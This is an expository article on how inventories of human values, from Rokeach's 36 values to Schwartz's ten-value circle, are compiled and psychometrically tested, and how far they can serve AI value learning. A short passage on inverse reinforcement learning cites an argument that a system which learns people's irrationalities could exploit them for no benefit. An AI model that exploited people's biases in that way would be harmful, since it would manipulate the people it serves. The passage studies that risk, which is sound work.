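# How inventories of human values are compiled, and what they can support in value learning for AI

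## What a value inventory is and what value learning needs from one

A value inventory is a fixed list of human values, usually with a questionnaire that measures how important each value is to a person. Psychologists and survey researchers compile such lists to compare people, generations and countries. The two best known are psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values, such as security, achievement and benevolence, and the moral foundations, a shorter list of moral concerns such as care, fairness and loyalty. AI researchers have used these lists in value learning, in which an AI system learns its goals from evidence about what people value instead of having a programmer write them by hand.

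### What counts as a value

In 1951, the anthropologist Clyde Kluckhohn defined a value as a conception of the desirable that influences which means and ends of action people choose (reproduced in the Encyclopedia of Religion and Society). Schwartz (1994), in *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?*, found wide agreement that a value is a belief, concerns desirable end states or ways of behaving, holds across situations, guides how people choose and judge, and is ranked relative to the person's other values. He wrote that security and independence meet these criteria, while thirst and a preference for blue ties do not.

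A woman ordering at a restaurant is hungry, which is a need that will go away when she eats. She would rather have steak than fish, which is a preference between two available options. She disapproves of intensive cattle farming. This is an attitude, a favourable or unfavourable judgement of a particular object. She waits for everyone to be served because the others would disapprove if she started early, so she is following a norm, a rule of conduct that a group enforces. Protecting nature is one of her values if it influences what she orders, how she travels and whom she votes for, and if she ranks it relative to other things she cares about, such as pleasure. Schwartz's *Basic Human Values* uses these two features, abstractness and ranking, to distinguish values from norms and attitudes.

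The ranking matters because most acts involve several values. The steak would give her pleasure but do some harm to nature. Schwartz (2022) holds that the trade-off between competing values guides conduct, and that people seldom notice their values until two of them conflict.

But because values are abstract, two people can give the same value the same rank and mean different things by it. Hanel, Foad and Maio (2021), in *Attitudes and Values*, describe a study in which people in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom thought of situations where a value such as equality is relevant. Their examples for equality included treating all children alike, equal pay for women and men, and abolishing racism. It was rare for more than half of the participants in a country to mention the same example. So knowing that someone ranks equality first still leaves a good deal unknown about what she would want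 done.

### From answers to a measure

An item is one question or statement in a questionnaire. Schwartz has used two designs, which he compares in *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (2021). In the Schwartz Value Survey (SVS), respondents rate abstract terms such as "equality" or "wealth" as guiding principles in their lives, from −1 (opposed to my values) to 7 (of supreme importance). In the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ), they read a short description of someone, such as "It is important to her to have a good time", and rate how much that person is like them. The portraits suit people who have never put their values into words but can recognise them in someone else.

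*Best Practices for Developing and Validating Scales* (Boateng, Neilands and colleagues, 2018) advises researchers who are turning a set of items into a measure to start with at least twice as many items as they mean to keep. They should test the wording in interviews with 5 to 15 people, give the draft to about 200 to 300 respondents, and drop the items whose answers correlate poorly with answers to the rest. A person's score for a value is usually the mean of their answers to the items that measure it.

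Raw means are flawed because some people give high ratings to everything. Suppose the woman with the menu averages 5.0 on the items about nature and 4.2 over all values, while her brother averages 5.5 and 5.4. His raw score for nature is higher, but hers is 0.8 above her overall average and his is only 0.1 above his. These differences are centred scores. They show value priorities, the relative importance that a person or group gives to the values on a list. Schwartz recommends using priorities for most research because other variables depend on trade-offs between values. Researchers could get priorities directly by asking people to rank the list, but in his 1994 article Schwartz preferred ratings because ranking forces people to separate values they consider equally important and gives them no way to mark a value they reject.

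Reliability is how far the items meant to measure one value agree with one another. The usual statistic is Cronbach's alpha (omega is a relative of it), and 1 is the maximum. For *k* items whose average correlation is *r*, the standardised form is

α = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

If items have an average correlation of 0.4, two give an alpha of 0.57, three give 0.67 and six give 0.80. Researchers commonly accept an alpha of 0.70, according to Boateng and colleagues, which is harder to reach with a short questionnaire. The 21-item PVQ in the European Social Survey has about two items per value, and Schwartz reports an average alpha of 0.57 for it, compared with 0.77 for the same ten values in a 57-item version. A high alpha doesn't prove that a scale is good, because five rewordings of one sentence would also produce one. To establish validity, meaning that the items measure the intended value,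 researchers need outside evidence, such as whether the scores predict anything.

Factor analysis explains the correlations among many items by a few underlying factors. If people who agree with a statement about forests tend to agree with one about rivers, and neither answer is correlated with answers about wealth, the first two items probably share a factor. An item's loading measures how strongly it depends on the factor; in the simplest case, it is the correlation between the two. At a loading of 0.30, the factor accounts for only 9 per cent of the variation in answers to the item, and Boateng and colleagues suggest keeping items at 0.40 and above. They also treat the factors found in the first sample as a hypothesis that researchers should test on a new one.

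Multidimensional scaling turns the same correlations into a map, with highly correlated items or values close together. It suits Schwartz's theory, which arranges values in a circle, with compatible ones side by side and conflicting ones opposite. The values are often less clearly separated on these maps than a list of ten suggests. Among 49 samples that took the SVS, Schwartz found all ten values in separate regions in 30 per cent. In 76 per cent, at least eight had separate regions, with at most one pair of neighbours mixed. He expects neighbours to mix, since he regards the circle as a continuum that researchers may divide as they find useful. The mixing is inconvenient for anyone who wants ten separate quantities as input to a computer.

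### Comparing two groups

Measurement invariance is the property that a questionnaire works the same way in different groups. In *Measurement invariance in the social sciences* (2023), Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues set out the standard model, which for a single item comes to

answer = ν + λη + ε.

η is how much the person really holds the value, λ is the item's loading (how far the answer rises when η rises by one), ν is the item's starting point, and ε is error. At the configural level of invariance, the same items belong to the same value in every group, but this does not justify comparing any numbers between groups. At the metric level, the loadings are also equal, so researchers may compare how the value relates to something else, such as age. They may compare group averages only at the scalar level, where the starting points are equal too.

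Suppose people in two towns value protecting nature equally, and their true average score is 4.0. They speak different languages, and the second town's translation uses a milder word for "important", which raises every answer to the nature items by 0.5. The averages are then 4.0 and 4.5, and a reader could wrongly conclude that the second town cares more about nature, when the whole difference comes from the translation. The correlation between nature scores and age within the second town would not change, because adding a constant to everyone's answers does not affect correlations. Centring, which subtracts each person's overall average from their scores, hardly helps. If the list has ten values, the extra 0.5 on one of them raises each person's overall average by only 0.05, so a false gap of 0.45 remains.

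Researchers test for scalar invariance by forcing the starting points to be equal across groups and checking whether the model fits the data much worse. This detects a translation that distorts one item out of three. It cannot detect the towns' translator if the items load equally, because a uniform shift of 0.5 produces the same data as a real difference in the value (in the equation, a rise in ν and an equal rise in λη have the same effect on the answers). Researchers have to prevent that kind of error through careful translation. For most of his questionnaires, Schwartz has each new version translated back into English by a bilingual who has not seen the English original, and it typically takes three rounds before he authorises it.

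Scalar invariance is hard to achieve. In *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test*, Cieciuch, Davidov and colleagues (2014) examined a version of the PVQ that measures 19 narrower values in eight countries. Exact scalar invariance held for 10 of the 19 values, and all 19 passed a more liberal test that tolerates small differences between countries. *The Dire Disregard of Measurement Invariance Testing in Psychological Science* (2025) reports that psychological studies rarely test for invariance, that the reporting is poor and that violations are frequent. Scalar invariance is still required when one of the groups is a language model filling in a questionnaire that psychologists wrote for people.

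### How value learning works

One argument for value learning is that people have trouble writing their values down. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) draws an analogy with machine translation and suggests that statistical algorithms may learn human values more successfully than people can state them as rules. It also acknowledges a chicken-and-egg problem, since learning values takes a powerful AI system and a powerful system ought to have the values already. One response is to have the machine start out uncertain about human values and learn about them from the choices people make, as in the computer scientist Stuart Russell's principles, which *Mammalian Value Systems* (2016) recounts. The machine's assumptions before it sees any evidence are its prior.

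Choices are the simplest evidence to work through. Suppose a system scores dishes from 0 to 1 on pleasure and on care for nature. Steak gets 0.9 for pleasure and 0.1 for nature, lentil curry gets 0.4 and 0.8, and bean salad gets 0.2 and 0.9. The system assumes that a diner picks the dish with the highest weighted sum of the two scores, and it has to infer her weights. If she picks the curry over the steak, she gives up 0.5 of pleasure for 0.7 of nature, so nature must weigh at least 0.71 times as much as pleasure. If she then picks the steak over the salad, the ratio can be at most 0.88. Two choices have narrowed the ratio to between 0.71 and 0.88, although a realistic system would allow for whims and need many more choices.

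The calculation works only because someone supplied the two columns, pleasure and nature. Without them, the system would have to discover that her choice depended on those values and not on the price, the waiter's advice or her friend's order. This is the main reason designers look for a list. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes this dependence explicit by treating each value as one component of a reward vector, the row of numbers that scores what an agent does. A shared list also makes it possible to compare people's values. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (2025) warns that a single value system can misrepresent a society whose members differ. With common columns, those differences can be represented as different weights. This assumes that the columns mean the same to everyone, which the study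 of equality in three countries gives some reason to doubt.

A system can also learn from ratings. Wynn and Sucholutsky (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, collected people's judgements of actions described in text, on ten aspects of human values that included ethics, honesty and fairness. The judgements served as rewards in a bandit task, in which an agent repeatedly picks one of several options and receives a reward. Agents whose representations of the actions were more like people's explored more safely and generalised better. The researchers still had to choose the ten aspects before collecting the judgements.

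Observed behaviour is easier to collect, because nobody has to answer questions. In inverse reinforcement learning, a system takes a record of what someone did and searches for the rewards that would make those actions sensible. But people don't always act sensibly. Our diner may have ordered the steak because it was at the top of the menu. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, argue that systems trained on behaviour risk mistaking irrationalities for values and optimising for them, and that a system which knows people's irrationalities can exploit them without giving anything of value in return. Using a model of a recommendation system, they conclude that it is better for an AI system to learn values directly than to learn biases first and then deduce values from behaviour.

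Questionnaire answers are self-descriptions, so they are a less direct route to people's values than they look. Sagiv, Roccas and colleagues (2017) acknowledge in *Personal values in human life* that personal values reflect what people think and say about themselves, and that researchers and laypeople sometimes have doubts for that reason. For example, a woman's answers may not match her choices if she gives nature the highest rating on the scale but still orders steak.

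### Four uses for a list

The least demanding use of an inventory is as a vocabulary for labelling. An annotator or a language model reads "let's take the train, it's better for the planet" and tags it "care for nature". The categories have to be clear enough for annotators to agree on them and broad enough to cover what people write, but the inventory doesn't have to produce scores.

When researchers use the inventory to measure people or models, they produce scores, and everything above about reliability and invariance applies to those scores.

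A developer can go further and make the list a training target, rewarding a model for answers that express certain values or match a certain profile. The list then becomes part of the objective, the quantity the system is trained to maximise, and gaps in it start to matter. A restaurant assistant trained only on pleasure and nature would not be rewarded for being honest about what is in the curry. Someone must also decide that these are the right values to promote. That decision is normative, because it concerns what people or machines ought to value or do, whereas an inventory is descriptive and records what people do value.

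The last use is as a prior. Before the diner orders, a system might guess that she ranks benevolence high and power low, since Hanel and colleagues report that people in most countries do. The guess is useful only if value priorities help predict what a person will choose or would want.

An inventory can work well for one of these uses and badly for another. Ten well-defined value words may be fine for tagging text even if their scores can't be compared between countries, and a questionnaire with excellent reliability may still be a poor objective to maximise. Which of the four uses do existing inventories support?

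## Rokeach's 36 values and other lists compiled from words and earlier lists

In 1931, the psychologists Gordon Allport and Philip Vernon published the Study of Values, which was the most widely used values questionnaire for decades. It has six types of value (theoretical, economic, aesthetic, social, political and religious), taken from the German philosopher Eduard Spranger. Allport and Vernon asked people about their interests and inferred their values from the answers. Hollen's *The Stability of Values and Value Systems* (1967) repeats an objection to this indirect approach, which is that two people may be interested in civil rights because of entirely different values. Some questions also became dated. According to Lijadi's *What are universally accepted human values that define 'a good life'?* (2019), later respondents didn't know who the polar explorers Amundsen and Byrd were, and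 the questions mentioned churches but no temples or mosques.

The social psychologist Milton Rokeach listed values by name and had people rank them. His Value Survey, which he presented in *The Nature of Human Values* (1973), contains 36 values and became the starting point for many later lists, including Schwartz's.

### How Rokeach chose the values

Half of Rokeach's values are terminal, meaning end states worth attaining: a comfortable life, an exciting life, a sense of accomplishment, a world at peace, a world of beauty, equality, family security, freedom, happiness, inner harmony, mature love, national security, pleasure, salvation, self-respect, social recognition, true friendship and wisdom. The other half are instrumental, meaning ways of behaving: ambitious, broadminded, capable, cheerful, clean, courageous, forgiving, helpful, honest, imaginative, independent, intellectual, logical,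 loving, obedient, polite, responsible and self-controlled.

As Schwartz recounts, Rokeach had no theory of value types to sample from, so he aimed for broad coverage. He collected several hundred terminal values from the literature, his own thinking, 30 psychology graduate students and about 100 adults in Lansing, Michigan. He then removed synonyms, overlapping values, values that were too specific and anything that wasn't an end state, which left 18. For the instrumental values, he started with 555 personality-trait words that another psychologist had taken from a much longer dictionary-based list, about 200 of which were positive. He kept one word from each group of synonyms and favoured words that differed most in meaning, that distinguished between social groups and that people could apply to themselves without sounding immodest.

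An earlier version of the survey had only 12 values in each list. It included a meaningful life, maturity and respect for others, none of which are among the final 36. According to Hollen, Rokeach's group chose the 12 after a series of pilot studies, dropping values that correlated highly with others, that failed to distinguish between groups of students, or that nearly everyone ranked very high or very low.

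These criteria make sense for a questionnaire that compares people. If everyone ranked health first, its rank would not distinguish one person from another. But a list meant to show what people care about would need to include health, especially if the list were to become an AI system's objective. Health is missing from Rokeach's 36 values. When the psychologist M. Brewster Smith asked people in the 1940s what they thought was important in life, health was the fourth most common answer, after economic security, home and family life, and freedom.

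Rokeach wanted the values to be reasonably comprehensive and universally applicable, but in 1973 he wrote that "no claim can yet be made that this is indeed the case".

### Ranking

Respondents rank the 18 terminal values by their importance as guiding principles in their lives, then do the same with the 18 instrumental values. Homant (1967), in *The Meaning and Ranking of Values*, made the task easier by having students first pick the six most important and six least important values, then rank the values within each group of six.

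Hollen argues that the main strength of ranking is that it resembles real decisions, in which people often have to give up one goal to reach another. But someone who cares intensely about all 18 values can produce the same ranking as someone who is lukewarm about all of them.

Ranking also causes a statistical problem. The ranks from 1 to 18 always add up to 171, so a respondent can't move one value up without moving another down. If the ranks of all 18 values vary equally across people, the average correlation between two values must be −1/17, or about −0.06, whatever those people believe. This built-in negative correlation makes ranks poorly suited to factor analysis. Rokeach concluded from his analyses that the 36 values probably couldn't be reduced to a few factors, but the ranking format may be partly responsible for that result.

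To find out how stable the rankings are, researchers can have people rank the same values twice and calculate Spearman's rank correlation,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where *n* is the number of values and *d* is the number of places a value has moved. In 1966, 210 students ranked the 12-value lists twice, seven weeks apart, and the median correlation was 0.65 for both lists. Hollen shows how much movement this allows. If every one of the 12 values moves three places, Σd² is 108 and ρ is 0.62. So the typical student's ranking had changed nearly that much in seven weeks. The values at the top and bottom moved less than those in the middle.

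Hollen expected that adding a short definition to each value would make the rankings more stable, but they became less stable. The researchers had also replaced some of the values, so the definitions may not be the cause. Rankings of the later 18-value lists made seven weeks apart had correlations of 0.71 (terminal) and 0.66 (instrumental), while a revised version of Allport and Vernon's indirect questionnaire reached 0.89 over one month. Hollen concluded that the 12-value rankings were reliable enough for telling groups apart, but not for correlating individuals' rankings with other measurements. This is a problem for using one person's ranking as a prior for what that person will choose.

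### Do people mean the same thing by the words?

Homant tested this with 264 students at Michigan State University, where Rokeach supervised the research. Some wrote up to five words or phrases to show what each value meant to them. Others did the same for 15 ordinary words, such as "refrigerator", "bride" and "thunderstorm", which were about as common as the value words and called to mind about as many things.

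For each pair of students, Homant divided the number of matching responses by the total number of responses. Suppose one student explains "a comfortable life" as money, leisure, rest and security, and another as rest, fun, home, family and money. Money and rest appear on both lists, so four of the nine responses match and the score is 0.44.

The average score was 0.146 for the ordinary words and 0.150 for the instrumental values, but only 0.085 for the terminal values. "Refrigerator" scored 0.25, which means that two students typically had at least one word in common. "Freedom" scored 0.045, or roughly one shared word for every four pairs of students. The scoring would have counted "rock" and "boulder" as different answers, but it was equally strict for the ordinary words. Some of the terminal values are phrases, which may be harder to define than single words, but that can't explain the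 low score for "freedom".

Other students rated the words on scales such as good–bad and kind–cruel, and agreed more about the terminal values than about the ordinary words. So students agreed in thinking highly of the terminal values, but not in how they described them. Homant also found no sign that people who ranked a value high understood it differently from people who ranked it low, so we can't tell from a person's ranking which meaning they have in mind.

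The students all attended one American university, so neither translation nor national culture can explain the differences in meaning. Homant's results, together with the study of what "equality" brings to mind in three countries, suggest that an AI system would need examples or definitions of a value like freedom as well as its rank.

### What Rokeach left out

Braithwaite and Law's *Structure of Human Values* (1985) examined how well Rokeach's 36 values cover what people value, and gave his survey qualified support. The main gaps they found were physical well-being and individual rights, but thriftiness and carefreeness were also missing. They recommended using ratings instead of rankings, and several items for each value. Rokeach's survey has one item per value, so researchers can't calculate Cronbach's alpha.

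Braithwaite and Law doubted that literature searches, earlier questionnaires and a researcher's intuition would necessarily turn up the values that matter to the people being studied. Lijadi cites other critics who thought interviews with 130 people were too small a basis for the list.

*The ECHO Method and the Study of Values* (1968) notes that Rokeach's survey has no negative values and doesn't separate what people think they ought to do from what they would like to do. Negative values could be important because what people want to avoid isn't always the opposite of what they want. The paper cites a study of employees in which the sources of satisfaction at work differed from the sources of dissatisfaction.

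The ECHO method uses broad, open-ended questions, and researchers classify the answers afterwards. In a forerunner from 1894, children aged nine to eleven said what a boy or girl must do to be called good. More than half gave answers involving obedience, and only about a quarter mentioned truthfulness. Open questions let respondents bring up values that the researcher didn't think of, but the researcher still has to decide which answers belong together.

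### Taking values from the dictionary

The lexical method is a more systematic way to collect candidates. It assumes that people have invented words for what matters to them, so a dictionary should contain most of their values. Researchers go through the dictionary and pick out every word that could name a value. They remove obscure words and near-duplicates, then ask a sample of people to rate how important the value named by each remaining word is to them. Factor analysis reduces the ratings to a few dimensions.

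Toivo Aavik and Jüri Allik used this method in *The Structure of Estonian Personal Values* (2002). They cut several hundred Estonian words down to 78 and found six dimensions, including benevolence and self-enhancement. Boele de Raad and colleagues, in *Values in a Cross-Cultural Triangle* (2016), compared lists that researchers had derived from the vocabularies of the Netherlands, Austria and Spain.

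Benjamin Wilkowski and colleagues (2020) applied the method to goals, which are closely related to values. They started with more than 140,000 English nouns, narrowed them down to about a thousand words for goals, and arrived at four dimensions: prominence, inclusiveness, negativity prevention and tradition. Negativity prevention, which covers avoiding bad outcomes, is one of the things Rokeach's survey lacks.

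The lexical method reduces the influence of researchers' own intuitions but doesn't remove it, because they still have to decide which nouns name values and how many factors to keep. The method also favours values that fit into one word. It would easily find "peace" and "beauty", but could miss protecting the environment, which takes a phrase in English.

### Merging the lists

Another way to compile a list is to compare existing ones and keep the values that recur. Cheng and Fleischmann's *Developing a Meta-Inventory of Human Values* (2010) compares 12 inventories, including Rokeach's and Schwartz's, groups their contents into 48 concepts, and keeps the 16 that appear in at least five inventories. Freedom and helpfulness appear in nine, and accomplishment, honesty and self-respect in eight. Broad-mindedness, creativity, equality, intelligence, responsibility, social order and wealth appear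 in six, and competence, justice, security and spirituality in five. Obedience, which many of the children mentioned in 1894, is excluded because it appears in only four.

The count depends heavily on which inventories were included. Six of the 12 concern managers or workplaces. Competence reached the threshold only because three inventories of managers' values contributed entries such as the allocation of resources. The inventories also aren't independent. Schwartz built on Rokeach, and so did the marketing researcher Lynn Kahle, whose list of nine consumer values is also one of the 12. A value that Rokeach included therefore had a better chance of being counted three times.

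Cheng and Fleischmann also had to judge which entries mean the same thing. They put informed consent under honesty, and Rokeach's salvation under helpfulness. Their copy of Rokeach's list has "health" where the 1967 version has "happiness", and happiness is not among their 48 concepts.

Lijadi's review, a working paper for the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis in Austria, was meant to help choose the components of a new measure of well-being. It covers 14 theories, not 14 human values as its abstract says. Many are theories of needs or welfare. One comes from research in 60 countries with over 60,000 people, most of them poor, and includes material well-being, bodily well-being and security. Lijadi finds three values in all the theories: positive social interaction, the fulfilment of basic needs, and subjective well-being.

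These three are so broad that almost any theory would include them. For example, Lijadi counts power as evidence of positive social interaction, and achievement as evidence of basic needs. Lijadi leaves religion off the list on the grounds that only two of the theories include it as a value, yet the same paper lists a religious type for Allport and Vernon and salvation for Rokeach.

| Value | Rokeach | Cheng and Fleischmann | Lijadi |
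|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom | Yes | Yes | No |
| Honesty | Yes | Yes | No |
| Friendship and love | Yes | No | Yes, under social interaction |
| Pleasure | Yes | No | Yes, under subjective well-being |
| Religion or spirituality | Yes, as salvation | Yes | No |
| Health | No | No | No separate entry |
| Protecting nature | No | No | No separate entry |

The two merged lists disagree on each of the first five values in the table, partly because they draw on different material. Only Rokeach's, Kahle's and Schwartz's lists appear in both reviews. Cheng and Fleischmann leave out theories that lack sufficiently specific categories, while Lijadi includes several of them. A merged list reflects the interests of both the researchers who wrote the original lists and the people who merged them.

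That does little harm when the list is a vocabulary for labelling text, because missing labels can be added later. Cheng and Fleischmann mainly had this use in mind. They suggest trying the 16 values on testimony from public hearings, combining those that annotators confuse and discarding those that rarely come up.

It's much harder to show that a list covers everything people value. Schwartz reports that virtually all the items in several earlier lists, including Rokeach's, fit one of his ten types, but says nobody can definitively settle whether the ten are exhaustive. Comparing lists can't reveal a value that every researcher overlooked, or that they all dropped because their respondents agreed about it.

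## Schwartz's theory of basic values

Schwartz approached this problem by asking what human life requires and deriving a list of values from the answer. He built on Rokeach's earlier method and drew on Braithwaite and Law's findings, but he wanted a reason to include each value and a reason to expect people everywhere to recognise it.

### From three requirements to ten values

According to Schwartz, all individuals and societies have to cope with three requirements: the biological needs of individuals, the demands of coordinated social interaction, and the survival and smooth functioning of groups. The basic values are the goals that people derive from these requirements and name so that they can talk about them and pursue them together.

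Conformity comes from the requirements of interaction and group survival. People who live or work together sometimes have impulses that would hurt or upset others. If they always acted on these impulses, cooperation would suffer and the group might fall apart. They therefore have to restrain themselves, and they come to value forms of restraint such as politeness and obedience.

In Schwartz's theory, the goal of self-direction is independent thought and action. It comes from people's biological need for a sense of mastery and their need for some autonomy and independence in dealing with others. People refer to this goal when they speak of creativity, curiosity or freedom.

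These derivations make both values plausible, but they are too loose to produce a particular list. Interaction is a reason for restraint in one derivation and for independence in the other, and there is no rule for how finely to divide the goals. The number of values has changed twice. In 1987, Schwartz and Wolfgang Bilsky derived eight domains in *Toward a Universal Psychological Structure of Human Values*: enjoyment, security, social power, achievement, self-direction, prosocial, restrictive conformity and maturity. All except social power appeared in samples from Germany and Israel, and *Toward a Theory of the Universal Content and Structure of Values* (1990) reports the same seven in Australia, Finland, Hong Kong, Spain and the United States.

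In 1992, Schwartz's *Universals in the content and structure of values* presented the list of ten values, with tests from 20 countries. Stimulation, tradition and universalism have no obvious counterparts among the eight earlier domains. Maturity is no longer a separate value, although Schwartz later described wisdom as the maturity aspect of universalism.

| Value | Goal | Requirements behind it |
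|---|---|---|
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | Interaction, group |
| Achievement | Personal success by social standards | Interaction, group |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Biology |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge | Biology |
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Biology, interaction |
| Universalism | Tolerance and protection for all people and for nature | Biology, group |
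| Benevolence | The welfare of people one often deals with | All three |
| Tradition | Respect for the customs and ideas of one's culture or religion | Group |
| Conformity | Restraint of actions that would upset others or break norms | Interaction, group |
| Security | Safety and stability of society, relationships and self | All three |

Universalism depends on circumstances more than the other values do. Schwartz says it emerges once people have contact with outsiders, realise that groups depend on one another, and notice that natural resources are scarce.

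Some of the values are hard to distinguish by behavior alone. A nurse who covers a colleague's shift because she cares about the colleague is acting on benevolence. If she does it to avoid annoying her manager, she is acting on conformity, which in Schwartz's account promotes cooperation as a way of avoiding trouble for oneself. A system with only the shift roster as data couldn't identify which value motivated her. Conformity is even closer to tradition, since both involve putting social expectations before oneself. Conformity means deferring to people such as parents and bosses, whose expectations can change, while tradition means deferring to customs handed down from the past. Schwartz kept the two apart because they were separate in his data, so the list is based partly on observation as well as on the three requirements.

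Schwartz also considered an eleventh value, spirituality, whose goal is to find meaning in life. It fits his definition of a value, but he doubted that it follows from the three requirements. If it doesn't, some cultures may not recognise it. He included five items for it in his questionnaire anyway. They grouped together in only 42 per cent of the samples, even though he had relaxed the rule to require only three of the five, so he left spirituality out.

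That is a good reason to leave it off a list of universal values, but many people may still care about it deeply. When Schwartz sorted the items into the ten values, "meaning in life" most often fell under benevolence. A system that used only the ten values would have to treat someone's search for meaning as concern for their friends and family, or ignore it.

### The circle

The ten values form a circle in this order: universalism, self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity and tradition, and benevolence. Conformity and tradition share a segment, with tradition on the outer side.

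Neighbouring values are compatible, meaning people can often pursue them in the same action. Power and achievement both involve social superiority and esteem. Universalism and self-direction both involve trusting one's own judgement and being comfortable with diversity. Values on opposite sides of the circle conflict. Someone seeking personal success tends to have less time for people who need help, so achievement conflicts with benevolence. Someone who accepts inherited customs is less likely to look for novelty, so tradition conflicts with stimulation.

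Schwartz summarises the circle with two dimensions. One contrasts openness to change (self-direction and stimulation) with conservation (security, conformity and tradition). The other contrasts self-enhancement (power and achievement) with self-transcendence (universalism and benevolence). Schwartz calls these four groups higher-order values. Hedonism belongs partly to openness to change and partly to self-enhancement.

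Schwartz compares the circle to a colour wheel, where red shades into orange with no natural dividing line. In 1992 he wrote that "our theory-based partitioning of the space is arbitrary" and that a better one might replace it. In *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (2012), Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues remark that researchers nevertheless went on to treat the ten values as separate.

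The circle, unlike a plain list, lets researchers predict the pattern of an attitude's correlations with all ten values. If an attitude correlates most positively with one value, its correlations with the others should fall steadily in both directions around the circle. Schwartz and Lilach Sagiv tested this by asking 151 Jewish teachers in Israel about their readiness for social contact with Israeli Arabs. Readiness correlated most positively with universalism, at 0.40. Going around the circle from there, the correlations were 0.32 for self-direction, 0.12 for stimulation, 0.10 for hedonism, 0.12 for achievement, 0.05 for power, −0.31 for security and −0.41 for tradition, then rose to −0.19 for conformity and 0.13 for benevolence. This fits the prediction, except that the correlation for achievement was slightly higher than the one for hedonism.

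This could help a system that has little evidence about someone. If it learns that a person ranks tradition very high, it can lower its estimate of how much they value stimulation before seeing them make any choice that involves novelty.

Researchers disagree about how strongly opposite values conflict. Braithwaite found two independent dimensions where Schwartz's circle has a single opposition. When people rated 18 goals for society, international harmony and equality formed one factor, and national strength and order formed another. These factors correspond to universalism and security, but they correlated positively in three samples, at 0.12, 0.23 and 0.38. Schwartz replied that whenever Braithwaite compared the factors with political attitudes and voting, they had opposite associations. He also argued that raw ratings tend to rise together because some people rate everything as important.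 As a result, more than 80 per cent of the correlations among his own survey's items are typically positive. When he controls for this tendency, the correlation between universalism and security changes from weakly positive to negative.

The reply is reasonable, but centring produces some negative correlation. If ten scores have equal variance and always add up to zero, the average correlation between pairs must be −1/9, or about −0.11. Centring doesn't determine which pairs are the most negative, so the circle is still a real finding, but it is about priorities. Someone who wants equality may want public order as much as anyone else does, and the conflict appears only when they have to choose between the two.

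### The Schwartz Value Survey

To test the theory, Schwartz wrote the SVS, which contains 56 specific values (57 in a later version). Of the original 56, 52 represent the ten basic values and four represent spirituality. Broader basic values have more items, so universalism has eight and hedonism has two. Each item comes with a short explanation, such as "SOCIAL JUSTICE (correcting injustice, care for the weak)" (Schwartz, 2023, *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*).

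Respondents first choose and rate their most and least important values, which gives them reference points for rating the others. On the scale from −1 to 7, a rating of 6 means "very important", 3 means "important" and 0 means "not important". The scale includes a negative rating because people in one culture may reject a goal that people in another find desirable.

The first 30 items are nouns, like Rokeach's terminal values, and the other 26 are adjectives, like his instrumental values. In a study of 166 Israeli teachers, the results were virtually the same whether a value appeared as a noun or as an adjective.

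Between 1988 and 1993, Schwartz and his collaborators gave the survey to 25,863 people in 97 samples from 44 countries. For each sample, he used multidimensional scaling to draw a map of the 56 items and checked whether the items for each basic value fell in a region of their own. He accepted a region if he had expected at least 70 per cent of the items in it to express that value.

All ten values had their own regions in 29 per cent of the samples. In another 39 per cent, eight had their own regions and the other two were mixed. Achievement and power were the most distinct, with separate regions in 94 and 92 per cent of samples, while conformity had one in only 60 per cent and benevolence in 63 per cent. If regions shared with an expected neighbour also count, all ten values appeared in 84 per cent of samples.

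Accepting shared regions makes the theory harder to refute, since mixing between neighbours then counts as support. The order of the values is a stricter test. Schwartz counted how many swaps of neighbouring values it would take to turn the observed order into the predicted one. For example, if hedonism appears between stimulation and self-direction, one swap corrects the order. Ten samples matched perfectly, and the median was 1.7 swaps. All but one sample needed significantly fewer swaps than chance would produce, which means fewer than 7. Teachers in Mexico and students in India were close to that limit, at 6.5. The match was generally better in Europe and other Western countries than in East Asia and South America.

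The two broad dimensions had the strongest support. Openness opposed conservation in 96 of the 97 samples, and self-enhancement opposed self-transcendence in 94. Schwartz concluded that the dimensions are nearly universal but that the exact order of the ten values is not.

### Who answered, and who chose the items

Of the 97 samples, 41 consisted of schoolteachers and 42 of university students. Schwartz acknowledged that his test was limited to literate contemporary cultures, but pointed out that the 12 samples of adults from mixed occupations fit the theory at least as well as the teachers and students did. This suggests that the fit doesn't depend on occupation, but it can't show how people without schooling would organise their values.

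Another worry is that Schwartz chose most of the items to represent his ten values. A survey with three items about excitement is likely to produce a cluster about excitement, and a value with no items can't appear. Among other precautions, Schwartz invited his collaborators to add values they thought were missing, and researchers in ten countries added up to ten each. Nearly all of the additions fell into existing regions. Chastity, for example, fell into tradition, and cleverness into achievement. The one exception was a group of four values about good citizenship, which formed its own region among Polish teachers but not among Polish students.

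Schwartz also looked for gaps in the maps. When he deleted all the items for a higher-order value, a hole appeared where they had been, so a hole in the full map would suggest that the survey was missing values. He found no large holes in the full map. This check can detect when a large part of the circle is missing, but omitting a narrow value that correlates with items already in the survey wouldn't leave much of a hole.

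Finally, Schwartz compared his values with categories that other researchers had found independently. A 1990 analysis of Rokeach's items produced seven dimensions, including conformity, self-direction, security and hedonism, and Schwartz matched each to one or more of his own values. The failure of the spirituality items also supports his case, because it shows that including items for a value doesn't guarantee that a region will appear.

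Together, these checks make it unlikely that the circle is just a product of the item selection. They are weaker evidence on whether the list is complete, for example in its treatment of health. Rokeach had left health out, and Schwartz included it as "healthy", an item for security. But the item's position varied between countries, and in a later collection of 255 samples it fell far from security in 45 per cent. Schwartz and colleagues suggested in 2012 that health may be another value, whose meaning varies considerably across cultures, but they didn't add it to the theory. Schwartz advises researchers to compare countries only on items that have a similar meaning everywhere. This makes comparisons fairer, but it excludes things that people everywhere may care about for different reasons.

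### Portraits instead of abstract words

The SVS was too long for general surveys, and adolescents and people with little education found it difficult. Some critics also objected to asking about values so directly and abstractly. The PVQ instead uses portraits of people that avoid the word "values". Respondents rate how much each person is like them, from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"). The portraits match the respondent's gender.

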